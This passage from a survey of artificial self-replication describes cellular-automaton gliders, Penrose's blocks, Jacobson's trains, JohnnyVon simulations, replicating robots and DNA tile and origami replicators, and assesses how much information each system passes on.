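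They also ask an easier question, whether a pattern under some Lenia rule can meet a version of their minimum condition for replication, in which a changing pattern appears in ever more places. Guillet and Jülicher's dividing cells look like good candidates in a closely related model. A proof would need a definition of how similar two patterns must be to count as copies, since patterns in a continuous field need not match exactly.

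The conjecture is still open. Gupta took a step towards it in September 2026 by building a logic gate from colliding Orbium gliders. One glider is the signal, and its presence means 1. A second glider, the control, crosses its path at a right angle and knocks it off course, so the output is 0. Without the control, the signal passes and the output is 1.

Orbium pulsates in a cycle of 24 steps, and the gate works wherever the control is in that cycle. It also tolerates shifts of up to about four cells in the control's path. Two gates in a row gave the right output for all eight combinations of inputs.

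Gupta could not meet two requirements for a general computer. First, a deflected signal would have to reach another gate, but its direction after a collision varies. On the route Gupta followed, the landing points had spread by about 16 cells after 70 cells of travel. Second, something would have to remove leftover gliders, and Gupta's search found nothing that could do this repeatedly. He concludes that whether Lenia can perform universal computation is "undetermined".

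Few other patterns could replace Orbium. Gupta collided nine other Lenia species with copies of themselves in 702 arrangements, and no collision left both patterns intact.

In Life, a glider can only be at whole-number positions, so small errors in its path cannot arise. In Omohundro's equations, hysteresis removes such errors at every tick. In Lenia, a glider recovers its shape after a collision but not its position or direction. A universal replicator would need some structure that corrects position and direction too. It would also need collisions that build new patterns, whereas Gupta's gate only blocks existing gliders or lets them through.

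## Units that move: from plywood blocks to JohnnyVon

A pattern in a grid or a field travels only because one place after another changes state. In another line of work, the units themselves move, as in von Neumann's kinematic model, and a structure copies itself by collecting loose units. Copying usually begins from a seed, a structure that somebody assembles and places among the loose units. The earliest such systems were toys from the late 1950s.

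### Plywood blocks in a channel

Freitas and Merkle credit the first known physical self-replicator to the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, who described it in 1957. Lionel Penrose explained in Scientific American's *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (1959) that they wanted to design simple bricks that could form a self-reproducing machine without ready-made parts such as wheels and photoelectric cells.

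Their first system has two kinds of block, A and B, made of plywood or hard rubber. The blocks slide along a channel but cannot pass one another. An A and a B can hook together in two ways, AB and BA, but only when both blocks are tilted correctly. What happens when somebody shakes the channel depends on what is in it:

- If all the blocks are loose, they collide but never hook together.
- If there is one AB pair, loose blocks that hit it tip into the right position and hook together as more AB pairs.
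- If there is one BA pair, the loose blocks form more BA pairs.

The seed therefore carries one bit of information, the choice between AB and BA, and the shapes of the blocks supply the rest. The seed still does more than a marked cell in the infection grid, because the same blocks could form either pair and the seed determines which.

Lionel Penrose set himself rules that exclude ordinary chain reactions. A self-reproducing structure must form from simpler units in its surroundings. The same units must be able to form at least two different self-reproducing structures, and no such structure may appear without a seed to copy. He added the last rule because biologists do not see living things arise spontaneously.

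He also set out principles about energy, which von Neumann had left out. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, each unit needs a neutral state, where its potential energy is lowest, and at least one activated state. Shaking supplies kinetic energy, and the structure stores some of it as potential energy in its activated units. Units must also be able to pass on their state by contact. The structure needs definite boundaries, which a crystal lacks. Guides such as the channel make correct joins more likely.

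A later machine moves about on a flat surface. Its units are columns of five stacked blocks with hooks, levers and ratchets, and its seed is two columns hooked together. It copies itself in three steps:

1. A neutral column joins the seed. It opens one of the two hooks that hold the seed together and sets a blocking device, so that only one more column can join.
2. A fourth column joins the group and opens the second hook.
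3. The group comes apart in the middle and leaves two pairs, each with one column from the old seed.

The blocking device stops the group from growing into a crystal. It also ensures that the group splits only when it has enough columns for two machines.

Penrose's most elaborate designs copy chains of any length roughly as a cell copies DNA, with A and B units acting as the "base pairs". Smith and colleagues later wrote that his units were all identical, so a chain could store information only in its length. That description does not fit the A and B blocks, and it probably does not fit the DNA-like chains either. Smith and colleagues also credit Penrose with a remedy for copies that come out as mirror images, a problem that arises only if a chain has a sequence.

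Edward Moore, who had proposed the first formal definition of self-replication, built a copy of the basic model and reported in 1962 that it worked reasonably well. A cybernetics organisation called Artorga sold sets of the blocks to schools and universities.

### Jacobson's model trains

Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor at Brooklyn College, used the kind of ready-made parts that Penrose avoided. He first imagined a machine with a motor, a plan and a sensor that would search a junkyard for parts and put them together. Because the motor would have had difficulty picking up a copy of itself and setting it down accurately some distance away, Jacobson let the parts move themselves instead.

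In 1958 he published a working system built from a model railway. Two kinds of self-propelled car, heads and tails, circulate in random order on a loop of track with several sidings. A head contains stored instructions in a device inspired by the punched card. A tail contains sensors and the equipment for switching the track. If all the sidings are empty, the cars simply go round. Copying starts when somebody puts a head and a tail together on a siding:

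1. The head directs the tail to watch for a free head. When one passes, the tail switches the track and the free head runs onto the next siding.
2. The pair diverts a free tail onto the same siding in the same way.
3. The first pair turns itself off. The second pair is now active and begins to fill the siding after that.

Each pair has one offspring, so the number of pairs grows steadily rather than exponentially. Futility Closet's *The Modern Prometheus* (2014) quotes Jacobson as saying that copying continues until the parts or the sidings run out, or until a mistake occurs, which he called a "mutation" and described as usually fatal.

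The trains carry less heritable information than the Penrose blocks. Every loose head already contains the instructions, so the parent passes on only the arrangement of a head in front of a tail, not a description. No other arrangement would copy itself. Jacobson designed a more advanced version in which the parent punches its plan into a blank card in a new car. This version would have copied its description as von Neumann's machine copies its tape, but Jacobson apparently never built it.

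Jacobson's trains also depend heavily on their track, which has spacers, end stops and motor cut-offs in the right places. He admitted that this environment was "extremely arbitrary", though he thought von Neumann's were equally so. He observed that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, while his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts". He suggested rating such models for elegance, with higher ratings for simpler parts and simpler surroundings. The plywood blocks do better than the trains by that standard.

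In 1959 the biophysicist Harold Morowitz, who cited Jacobson as his inspiration, described another system, made of two kinds of electromagnetic parts floating in water.

### Arbib's cells that weld and move

In *Simple Self-Reproducing Universal Automata* (1966), Michael Arbib, then at Stanford, made movement part of a grid's rule, so that a machine can shift an object without rebuilding it. He wanted a machine that was easier to program. Von Neumann's 29-state cells are simple, but a machine made from them is very complicated and slow.

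Arbib's cells are much more elaborate. Each has 25 registers:

- 20 registers hold instructions, such as orders to neighbouring cells.
- One register holds a single bit, which can serve as a mark on a tape.
- Four registers record whether the cell is welded to its neighbour on each side.

He did not count the possible states, but there would be 2²⁵, or about 34 million, even if each register had only two settings.

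Cells that are welded together, directly or through other cells, move as one object. If any cell in the set receives an order to move, and no cell receives a conflicting order, the whole set shifts one square. A cell disappears if it runs into a cell from another set, unless that set has orders to move the same way. If two sets try to enter the same empty square, that square becomes blank.

A tape can therefore be a welded strip of cells that slides back and forth. Arbib's machine has a control head of two cells, with a program strip above it and a tape strip below. The program cell directly above the head loads an instruction into it. The head carries out the instruction on the tape cell below, then slides the program strip along by one cell and starts again.

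The machine, which has no construction arm, builds each new cell in one fixed place above the program strip and then pushes it into position. Three program cells are enough to build one new cell. The first two each load eight of the new cell's instructions. The third loads the last four, sets the bit and the welds, and moves the new cell.

To copy itself, the machine first copies its tape into position and then builds the machine that the tape describes. Arbib proved that such a machine exists by giving it a tape with its own description. He did not lay out every cell, and he left readers to work out, as an exercise, how to change the design so that the copied tape does not block the construction.

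Unlike the rule of an ordinary cellular automaton, the move rule is not local. A strip a million cells long moves in one step, so a cell at one end can respond at once to an instruction that reaches the other end. Arbib acknowledged this exception. He had taken the idea of welding from von Neumann's 1948 lectures, and his strips move like perfectly rigid girders.

He also answered the objection that self-replication is trivial if the cells are complicated enough. He claimed that parts of one level of complexity can form self-reproducing machines of any higher level, including universal computers.

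### Molecules that freeze on the grid

Other mobile automata on a grid, such as Turing machines that walk across it in several dimensions, move one at a time. In Squirm3, which Tim Hutton of University College London published in 2002, many small units wander at random and react with one another.

In Hutton's *Evolvable Self-Replicating Molecules in an Artificial Chemistry*, each unit is a simulated atom that occupies one cell. Atoms in adjacent cells may bond. A seed molecule, a string of bonded atoms, copies itself in a soup of free atoms through a series of reactions. Hutton compares these molecules to DNA. He reports that they can also arise without a seed under the right conditions, and that interactions between them can produce mutants that outperform their parents.

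The grid makes movement difficult because an atom cannot move out of the neighbourhood of any atom it is bonded to. In a larger molecule, nearly every move would violate this rule for at least one bond, so the whole molecule freezes until some of its bonds break. Arbib avoided the problem by moving a whole set at once, which required his non-local rule.

Smith and colleagues saw this freezing as a typical effect of using a grid to model moving matter. They had built their own system, which uses continuous space, before they learned of Hutton's.

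### JohnnyVon's T-shaped units

JohnnyVon's units, which Smith and colleagues call codons, drift in a thin layer of virtual liquid. Each unit is permanently type 0 or type 1. It is shaped like a T and has four arms, although only three are visible because the shortest lies along the stem. Each arm has a circular field at its tip that acts on the fields of other units when they overlap.

| Arm | Length | What it does | Alignment needed to bond |
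|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 | Bonds to the right arm of another unit | Within π/256 radians (0.7°) |
| Right | 7 | Bonds to the left arm of another unit | Within π/256 radians (0.7°) |
| Stem | 4 | Bonds to the stem of a unit of the other type | Within π/3 radians (60°) |
| Hidden arm | 1 | Repels the hidden arms of other units when switched on | Not applicable |

Units that bond side by side form a strand, and the order of their types encodes a string of bits. Two strands joined stem to stem form a double strand.

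Every field can be small, with a radius of 0.01, or large, with a radius of 4 (6 for the hidden arm). All the fields of a loose unit are small. When two units bond side by side, the fields on the bonded arms become large, and so do the fields on both stems. The rules for stems have three consequences:

- **Two loose units** can bond by their stems, but random jostling usually pulls them apart quickly.
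- **A loose unit and a unit in a strand** form a bond that survives the jostling, so strands collect loose units.
- **Two units already in strands** cannot start a new stem bond, so finished strands ignore each other. They can only keep a bond that they formed earlier.

At every step, JohnnyVon makes a small random change to each unit's speed and spin to imitate collisions with molecules of the simulated liquid. Viscosity then slows both down. Bonded tips pull on each other like the ends of a spring, with a force that grows with distance until their fields no longer overlap and the bond breaks. Another force twists bonded units so that their arms line up, and damping keeps the springs from oscillating forever. Units can slide over one another, so a wall of strands never traps a loose unit.

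Internally, each unit is a finite automaton with 144 states. Four fields can each be small or large, and two other variables have three values each, which gives 16 × 9 combinations, some of which never occur. Smith, Turney and Ewaschuk counted 288 states in the first report, *JohnnyVon* (2002), because they included both types of stem field, although each unit has only one.

A unit also has a position, an angle, a velocity and a record of which units it is bonded to. Smith and colleagues compare these properties to the grid in a cellular automaton because they describe relations between units rather than the units themselves.

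### How a double strand splits

A strand holds loose units by their stems, which lines up their side arms well enough for the units to bond to one another. Once the new strand is complete, it has to separate from the old one. No unit can detect the state of the whole strand, so the units pass signals between neighbours to establish that it is complete.

One of the two extra variables records whether a unit is at an end:

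- **0** is the starting value.
- **1** means that the unit has a stem partner and exactly one side neighbour, so it might be at an end.
- **2** means that its stem partner also appears to be at an end.

At a true end of the double strand, both partners have only one side neighbour, and both reach 2. At a gap in the new strand, the new unit has one side neighbour but its partner in the old strand has two, so the new unit stays at 1 until the gap closes.

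The other variable controls the split:

1. A unit with no left neighbour becomes "ready" if both it and its partner are at 2.
2. The "ready" state passes along the strand from neighbour to neighbour. Any unit at 1, in either strand, blocks it.
3. If "ready" reaches the far end, the strand must be complete. The last unit switches to "splitting", which spreads back the way the signal came.
4. The hidden arms switch on their large fields, which break the stem bonds and push the strands apart. After 150 units of simulated time, or 1,000 steps, the fields shrink again.

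Penrose's blocking device does a similar job mechanically, but it always allows exactly four columns. JohnnyVon's signal works for a strand of any length.

### A run with a seed and a run without

For the first experiment, Smith and colleagues placed a strand of eight units, 00011001, among 80 loose ones.

| Step | State of the simulation |
|---|---|
| 250 | The seed is alone among loose units |
| 6,325 | Six units have attached to it, with no side bonds yet |
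| 18,400 | Eight units have attached, and one side bond is missing |
| 22,000 | The new strand is complete and the two strands split |
| 25,950 | Both strands are collecting loose units |
| 30,850 | The daughter strand has made a copy of its own |
| 127,950 | Only a few loose units remain |

The run took about 45 minutes on a 600 MHz desktop computer. The seed copied itself reliably in many runs with different random numbers.

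Eighty loose units could make at most ten new strands. In practice the units run out before ten are complete, because many strands hold partial copies they can't finish. The soup ends as a stable collection of incomplete double strands.

The second experiment began with 88 loose units and no seed. At about step 164,450, two units happened to bond side by side, and the pair copied itself soon afterwards.

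The narrow bonding angle explains why this took so long. Two side arms meeting at a random angle would be within π/256 of a straight line about once in 256 times, and their fields, only 0.01 in radius, also have to touch. For stems, the permitted angle would occur about one time in three. Smith and colleagues chose the narrow angle so that strands would rarely form by accident, while units held on a strand would bond dependably. A wider angle would make spontaneous strands and copying errors more common.

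### Mirror images

The copy of a strand differs from the original. Each unit bonds to a stem of the other type, so every 0 faces a 1 and every 1 faces a 0. The new strand also runs in the opposite direction, because a unit cannot flip out of the plane and must turn half a circle to reach another unit's stem.

For the seed in the first experiment:

- The original strand is 00011001.
- Swapping each 0 and 1 gives 11100110.
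- Reading this backwards gives the daughter strand, 01100111.

The same two steps turn 01100111 back into 00011001, so the granddaughter matches the seed. A long run ends with roughly equal numbers of the two kinds of strand.

As a remedy, Penrose suggested making the pattern symmetrical. Joining a string to its own mirror copy gives 0001100101100111. Swapping the digits gives 1110011010011000, and reading that backwards gives the original 16 digits, so every copy is exact. However, the 16 units carry only 8 bits of information.

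### Short strands win

Doubling the length also slows copying, because a strand of *n* units needs *n* loose units to arrive and *n* − 1 side bonds to form before it can split. In rare runs with an eight-unit seed, a two-unit strand appeared by chance, multiplied faster, and soon outnumbered the eight-unit strands.

Mutation in JohnnyVon occurs when a strand breaks or when units accidentally join. Accidental joins could in principle lengthen a strand, but Smith and colleagues never saw this happen. Their first report said that JohnnyVon "fully supports evolution" because it has inheritance, mutation and selection. Their revised paper claimed only "a limited degree of evolution". The second wording is fairer because selection favours strands that carry almost no information, much as it favours small loops in Sayama's grid, and in a closed container it stops when the loose units run out.

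### What JohnnyVon leaves out

A JohnnyVon strand carries a genetic code in its sequence of bits, but the sequence has no effect on what the strand does. In von Neumann's terms, JohnnyVon has a tape and a copier but no builder, and the copier is spread out among the units. A strand can make only more strands, so JohnnyVon is not a universal constructor.

Smith and colleagues also acknowledged that they had invented the forces to make copying work and to keep the computation manageable. Electrical forces have unlimited range, while JohnnyVon's fields stop at a fixed distance. Real particles do not have colour-coded fields that switch between two sizes. These features are design choices and give no evidence about what self-replication requires in nature. The moving units are more lifelike than cells on a grid, but Jacobson's criticism of his own trains also applies to them, since each is a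 fairly complicated machine that the simulation supplies ready-made.

Self-replication is different from self-assembly, in which units join into a larger structure through their own local interactions, with no central builder. A crystal of synthetic DNA tiles can assemble itself without copying any earlier crystal. Von Neumann's machine replicates without self-assembly, because a central control directs the construction, while JohnnyVon's strands both replicate and self-assemble.

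### Strands that fold into a mesh

A later version, JohnnyVon 2.0, uses the code to build structures. Ewaschuk and Turney (2005), in *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing*, took the idea from Nadrian Seeman's work with DNA, which can both carry information and serve as a building material.

The new version has four types of unit. During copying, each unit bonds only to a unit of its own type, so the strand 1-2-3 yields 3-2-1, the same types in reverse order. Fields no longer change size, which makes mutations much rarer. Ewaschuk and Turney had manufacturing in mind, where mutations are unwanted.

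A strand has two stages of life. In the first it is roughly straight and makes copies. The unit at its left end counts the time since a loose unit last attached anywhere along the strand. If the count reaches a limit, the strand folds, and a folded strand can no longer copy itself. The types of neighbouring units set how sharply it bends between them:

- Two units of type 2 bend by 120°, so 2-2-2 closes into a triangle.
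- Two units of type 4 bend by 60°, so six of them make a hexagon.
- Types 2 and 4 together bend by 90°, which gives squares.
- Types 2 and 3 together bend by 45°, which gives octagons.
- Type 1 never bends, so it lengthens a side.

The strand 2-4-2-1-2-4-2-1, for example, folds into a rectangle three units long and one unit wide. The folded shapes drift about and join at their edges into a mesh. Von Neumann's machine both copies its tape and interprets it, and JohnnyVon 2.0 uses its strands in the same two ways, since copying passes on the sequence and folding interprets it. In JohnnyVon 2.0, however, the strand itself becomes the shape it describes, and it stops serving as the description when it folds.

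Folding also removes the deadlock that ended the earlier runs. In one run, the seed 2-2-2 started among 54 loose units and first copied itself after 2,385 steps. By step 44,235, nearly all the loose units had attached to unfinished copies. As waiting strands folded, they released the units they held, which let other strands finish copying.

| Mesh | Loose units at the start | Steps | Shapes in the mesh |
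|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 201 | 246,000 | 50 |
| Squares | 200 | 498,600 | 24 |
| Hexagons | 160 | 448,600 | 20 |
| Octagons | 120 | 1,107,400 | 9 |

The largest mesh had 234 triangles. Strands with two types of unit copy more slowly, because each loose unit fits in fewer places. Larger shapes also drift more slowly towards their places in the mesh.

Because the mesh is flexible, shapes sometimes join it wrongly. Two may overlap in the same gap, or five triangles may close into a strained pentagon where six should form a hexagon. When units detect an overlap, or a bond that stays at the wrong angle for too long, the affected shape unfolds and goes back to copying. If a strand breaks unexpectedly, all its units separate and become loose again. These corrections use only signals between neighbouring units.

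The user can choose the shape of the holes in the mesh by choosing the seed, but cannot control the mesh's size or outline, and it sometimes grows with large gaps. The simulation does not conserve energy, and the inner workings of the units remain abstract. JohnnyVon 2.0 is still not a universal constructor. Ewaschuk and Turney suggested that a universal constructor in their world might be a system that could build any finite flat structure of bonded units from a design encoded in a seed. Ideally the seed would be much shorter than the structure, though this might be impossible for a structure with no regular pattern.

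### Later particle systems

Hutton also left the grid in a 2004 model, in which atoms move in straight lines through continuous space until they hit something and react. Each new chain builds a closed wall around itself, rather like a biological cell. Ewaschuk and Turney note that Hutton's atoms are points, so his model runs faster than JohnnyVon, but points have no orientation and cannot be twisted or bent into shapes.

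*Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce* (2023) describes a more recent particle system that produces enclosed membranes instead of chains. The paper points out a trade-off among earlier systems. In a particle model called PPS, replicators form spontaneously but have no clear way to evolve. Squirm3 and a system called DigiHive have ordered structures that pass on information, but according to the paper these cannot form spontaneously. For Squirm3, this contradicts Hutton's report that his replicators emerge from a random soup.

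JohnnyVon's results fit the trade-off better. Its eight-unit strands can copy any sequence but need a seed, and the only strands that Smith and colleagues report forming without one have two units, enough to store two bits.

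## Replicators built from robots, DNA and living cells

JohnnyVon's designers could choose the forces between its units, but people who build physical replicators have to work with real magnets, motors, molecules and cells. Most have made the task easier by starting from elaborate ready-made parts, putting them in convenient places, or steering the replicator themselves.

### Toy bricks on painted lines

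From about 2002, Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built a series of replicating robots, largely from Lego kits. Suthakorn and Chirikjian (2006) list the stages in *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection*. An operator steered the first robots by remote control. Next, a remote-controlled robot built fixtures that automatically helped assemble the copy. The 2003 robot needed no operator.

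That robot consists of four subsystems: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a unit with a gripper and sensors. It works on a surface of 2 by 3 metres, where blue lines lead to the parts and a silver spot marks the place for assembly. Freitas and Merkle reprint the full procedure, which comes down to four stages:

1. The robot follows a line to the right tread, detects it with a light sensor and grips it.
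2. It follows another line to the silver spot, where the copy's controller is waiting, and pushes the tread into place. Magnets and shaped blocks line up the joint.
3. It fetches the left tread and then the gripper unit in the same way.
4. It returns to the start. The copy switches itself on 20 seconds after completion, follows the line to the start and begins a copy of its own.

One cycle took 135 seconds. In more than 20 trials, Jackrit Suthakorn, who designed the robot, saw only slight gripping errors, which he traced to badly placed parts. He reported that all the replicas could complete the same process. A NASA study team had proposed this "fertility test" in 1980, and few later machines have passed it.

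Suthakorn believed this was the first fully functional autonomous self-replicating robot. Jacobson's model trains had run without an operator 45 years earlier, but Suthakorn and Chirikjian count them as self-assembly because the cars drove themselves. In their usage, a self-replicating machine actively puts together passive parts.

The Lego robot passes very little on to its copy, because the copy's controller is a complete computer that already contains the program, and the painted floor shows where everything goes. Suthakorn and Chirikjian considered the prebuilt controller the main shortcoming. They argued that a truly self-replicating robot would build its own controller from transistors, resistors and capacitors.

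Students on a 2003 course at Johns Hopkins built three machines that tried to copy a control circuit. One follows von Neumann's scheme. Optical sensors read a strip of code three bits at a time, with black for 0 and white for 1. Two arms then assemble a new circuit on one board and a new strip of code on another.

The other two machines have no code and copy themselves by self-inspection, as Laing's theoretical machines do. Every component of the circuit carries a black-and-white mark. A reading head moves along the circuit and sends its signals into the circuit, which then opens the feeder holding the matching component. In one version the components slide down an incline into a row.

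Suthakorn and Chirikjian concluded from watching the students that self-inspection was simpler and more robust. They gave no success rates, so this is an impression from three class projects. All three machines copy only the circuit, and people have to build the arms, feeders and tables. Suthakorn and Chirikjian compared this to deer, which reproduce in a forest without reproducing the forest. The comparison is generous, because the machinery here places every component of the new circuit, while a forest does not assemble a fawn.

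Later robots from the group worked without other kinds of help. One assembled six subsystems instead of four. *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot that has no computer but still works in prepared surroundings. *A stochastic self-replicating robot capable of hierarchical assembly* (Kaloutsakis and Chirikjian, 2011) describes a system that doesn't need prepared surroundings. One working robot, the seed, moves at random among loose modules and sets off a chain reaction that turns them into more robots. With an extra layer of connectors, the finished robots can join into larger formations.

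### Cubes that swivel

Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University instead built robots from identical plastic cubes about the size of a fist, which Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues (2005) described in *Self-reproducing machines*. According to *Machine Copy* in Science News Explores, each cube contains a motor, electromagnets and a small processor, and is cut diagonally into two halves. When the motor turns one half against the other, the cubes above it swing over, so a stack can bend down to the table and straighten up again.

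The replicating robot is a column of four cubes. Von Bubnoff (2005), in *Robots master reproduction*, describes how it makes a copy:

1. The parent bends down and puts its own top cube on the table, where it becomes the base of the copy.
2. The parent picks up a new cube with its electromagnets and stacks it on that base.
3. When the copy becomes too tall for the parent to reach the top, the copy bends down and helps the parent add the next cube.
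4. Two columns of four cubes end up side by side.

A robot built from cubes copied itself in two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. Nobody steered the robot, but people kept putting new cubes at fixed feeding stations, and plates in the floor supplied the power. The published run produced one copy. Lipson said that more complex shapes were possible in principle but that robots with more cubes raised practical difficulties. In 2007 members of Lipson's laboratory described further physical and simulated replicators, some designed by hand and others produced by artificial evolution.

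The cubes are more uniform than the Lego parts, but each is a small robot. The parent stacks them in the right order and position. Because the cubes are all alike, their order carries no information, and a four-cube column can pass on little more than its height.

### Tiles on a cushion of air

In 2005 Saul Griffith, Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a machine that copies information, described in *Self-replication from random parts*. Its parts are electronic tiles in two colours that float on an air table and drift at random. The seed is a string of five tiles, and the order of the colours stores five bits.

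Each tile has latches on its edges and a small program. When two tiles touch, they latch, exchange information about their states, and either stay together or let go. Loose tiles of the right colour therefore collect along the seed string, while wrong ones come off. Once a complete second string has formed, the two strings separate and each can serve as a template.

The system improves on the Lego robot and the cubes because nobody steers the tiles or lays them out, and because the same tiles can copy any five-bit sequence. But the seed contributes only a sequence, since every loose tile already contains the complete rules for copying. The colours also have no effect on what a string does. The first JohnnyVon has both limitations.

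Griffith and colleagues suggested that miniaturised, mass-produced versions of such parts could make self-fabricating systems. The parts would be hard to mass-produce, since each needs latches, sensing and a processor.

### Robots made from their own building material

A robot that builds ordinary structures could also build robots if both were made of the same pieces. Amira Abdel-Rahman, Neil Gershenfeld and colleagues at MIT explored this idea in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022). Their assembler robots are short chains of lightweight lattice pieces. A robot moves like an inchworm over the structure it is building, carries one piece at a time and fixes it in place. In principle it can assemble another robot like itself, or a larger one, with the same movements it uses to extend a wall.

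Deciding whether to build another robot is a planning problem, because a new robot speeds up the rest of the job but takes time to build. A larger robot carries more but takes even longer to build. Gershenfeld said that a fully autonomous system, able to plan the best building sequence and assemble both large structures and larger robots, was still years away. The word "self-replicating" in the title therefore describes the aim better than the result.

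*Morphogenetic Assembly and Adaptive Control for Heterogeneous Modular Robots* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) describes a simulation of a related system, in which a two-footed builder with an arm walks over a structure and rearranges 12-centimetre cubes of three types: plain blocks, joints and wheels. The builder can turn the cubes into a four-legged robot, merge that robot with a wheeled one, and separate the two again. A controller then computes how the new body should move. The builder never assembles a second builder, so this is automatic robot construction without replication. Using different types of cube complicates the planning, and without a penalty for putting the wrong type in a place, the planner often failed to find a sequence of moves.

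### Truss Links

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group built robots that grow by absorbing loose parts. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024; journal version 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues set two conditions for such growth. The robot may get physical help only from robots made of the same parts, and it may take in only energy and more of those parts. The conditions do not cover steering, and a person controlled the robots from a keyboard in all the physical experiments.

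The Truss Link is a bar-shaped robot 28 centimetres long that can stretch to 43 centimetres. It weighs 280 grams, runs on batteries and has magnets at its ends that can attach to other links from many angles. The materials for one link cost more than $200. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards.

Growth from single links to the final robot goes as follows:

1. Three links form a triangle and three others form a three-pointed star.
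2. The triangle and the star join into a flat shape, a diamond with a tail.
3. This shape crawls off a ledge, leans against an obstacle and folds up into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base.
4. The tetrahedron picks up a seventh link and uses it as a walking stick, which makes it about two-thirds faster on a slope.

The robot in the last stage can help others form. It climbs onto a slotted platform, and a triangle and a star crawl underneath and connect at one corner. The helper reaches down through the slot with its walking stick, attaches to that corner and lifts it. The free arms of the star shuffle towards the other corners of the triangle and attach, completing a new tetrahedron. The helper lets go and the new robot crawls away, about ten minutes after the start.

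This falls just short of replication. The new tetrahedron has six links and its helper has seven, so the offspring cannot help anything else until it finds a walking stick of its own. Wyder and colleagues did not test a second generation.

They also argue that help from another robot makes tetrahedra much easier to form, but their results support this only weakly. Without help, they made 37 attempts while adjusting the course, and then the first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt. With help, they ran 61 trials to find a good set-up, and then three of ten attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, one success in six is not clearly different from three in ten, though the helper does make the ledge unnecessary.

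Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulated trials of 20 minutes each, with random motor commands instead of an operator. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of them, partly because the links started in favourable positions, but no trial produced a tetrahedron. They concluded from the operator's success that longer or more numerous trials would have produced some, and so that links could grow even by acting at random. That does not follow, because the operator could see the robot and learn from each failure.

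### Robotic budding

In October 2026 the same laboratory reported a complete copy of a robot made from a single type of module (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Robotic Budding*). Each module consists of two triangular segments connected by two motorised joints. It contains a battery and a small computer, and has five magnets at each end. Any end can attach to any other. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal" with rear flippers.

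To copy the seal, an operator watches it and steers it with single commands to step forward, turn left or turn right. The operator guides it to five loose modules scattered on the floor, and magnets attach each module on contact. The new modules are still flat when they attach. They fold into a second seal while joined to the first, and a programmed sequence of movements then pulls the two apart at the intended joint. The trilobite copies itself in the same way from three loose modules.

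All the original modules stay in the parent, and all the new ones go into the offspring. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore call the process budding, and they measure it with a "segregation index". For a robot with *n* modules,

σ = (original modules in the parent + new modules in the offspring) / 2*n*

The index σ measures where the material ends up, regardless of which robot does the work. Budding gives σ = 1. In the Penrose machine with columns, each daughter pair has one old column and one new one, so σ = 1/2. If the Cornell robot gives away only its top cube, σ = 3/4.

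The report describes one successful copy in each form and gives no times or failure counts. The operator judged by eye whether a module had attached. The offspring seal made several turns on command, but nobody has yet tried to make an offspring reproduce. The Lego robot of 2003 is still ahead on the fertility test. But budding works without painted lines or feeding stations, and one module design serves for two different bodies. The Columbia group plans to replace the operator with sensors and to test a second generation.

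### DNA tiles and origami

Cells use enzymes to copy strands of DNA. Nadrian Seeman, Paul Chaikin and their colleagues at New York University set out to copy larger patterns without enzymes, using DNA as a building material. In *Self-replication of information-bearing nanoscale patterns* (2011), Tong Wang, Ruojie Sha and colleagues used tiles, each woven from several DNA strands. Short loose ends on each tile bind only to matching ends on other tiles.

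The seed is a row of seven tiles. Matching tiles line up along it and join into a complementary daughter row, which then separates from the seed. The daughter row serves as the template for a granddaughter row identical to the seed, so recovering the original sequence takes two rounds of copying, as in JohnnyVon. The seed determines only the order of the tiles, and the researchers designed and prepared the tiles beforehand.

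*Robust self-replication of combinatorial information via crystal growth and scission* (2012), by Rebecca Schulman, Bernard Yurke and Erik Winfree, describes DNA tiles that form long, ribbon-shaped crystals. The sequence of tiles across a ribbon stores four bits, and each new layer copies that sequence as the ribbon grows. Breaking a ribbon with mechanical force creates new ends that can grow, so the number of copies can rise exponentially.

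Schulman and colleagues found that the crystals copied 99.98% of bits correctly, and that 78% of the four-bit sequences were still correct after two generations. Each growing end made about 40 copies of the sequence per generation. Unlike the growing crystals that von Neumann ruled out, these can inherit random changes, since a wrong tile in one layer can pass to later layers.

The New York group achieved sustained exponential growth in 2017. In *Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts*, Xiaojin He, Sha and colleagues used DNA origami, a technique that folds one long strand into a chosen shape with the help of many short ones. Their flat "rafts" copy in pairs. Each cycle has three stages:

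1. At a low temperature, two loose rafts attach to an existing pair and lie side by side.
2. Ultraviolet light creates permanent bonds between the two new rafts.
3. Heat breaks the weaker bonds between the new pair and the old one, so that both can act as templates in the next cycle.

The rafts made more than 7 million copies in 24 cycles, so the number of pairs grew by a factor of about 1.93 per cycle on average. Perfect doubling would have given nearly 17 million.

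The group also made two species that respond differently to acidity. At one acidity the first species copied itself about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the second, and at another the advantage reversed. When both shared a vial, the acidity determined which one took over. This was selection between two species the researchers had designed, and no new species appeared by mutation.

In 2019 the group reported cross-shaped origami tiles that produce four to eight or more offspring per parent in each cycle. The parent starts a ladder-shaped crystal, ultraviolet light fixes the rungs, and heat releases them. The researchers also made their method with one offspring per parent about a thousand times faster.

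All these systems copy an arrangement of parts made in the laboratory. They also stop without the cycles of heat and light, but those cycles contain no information about the pattern. Like day and night, they affect every pair in the vial in the same way at the same time, and an operator does not have to guide any particular molecule.

*Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots* (2023), by Feng Zhou, Chaikin and colleagues, describes the device from the New York work that came closest to a builder. It is about 100 nanometres in size. It grips separate DNA parts, folds to bring them into position, holds them while ultraviolet light welds them together, and releases the product. Folding also gets it past the limits of flat templates. The robotic seals use a similar method, collecting flat parts and folding them into a body. The nanorobot can copy itself and, unlike the seals, the cubes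 and the rafts, can also build something other than itself. Its operators still control each stage from outside with temperature and light.

### Clusters of frog cells

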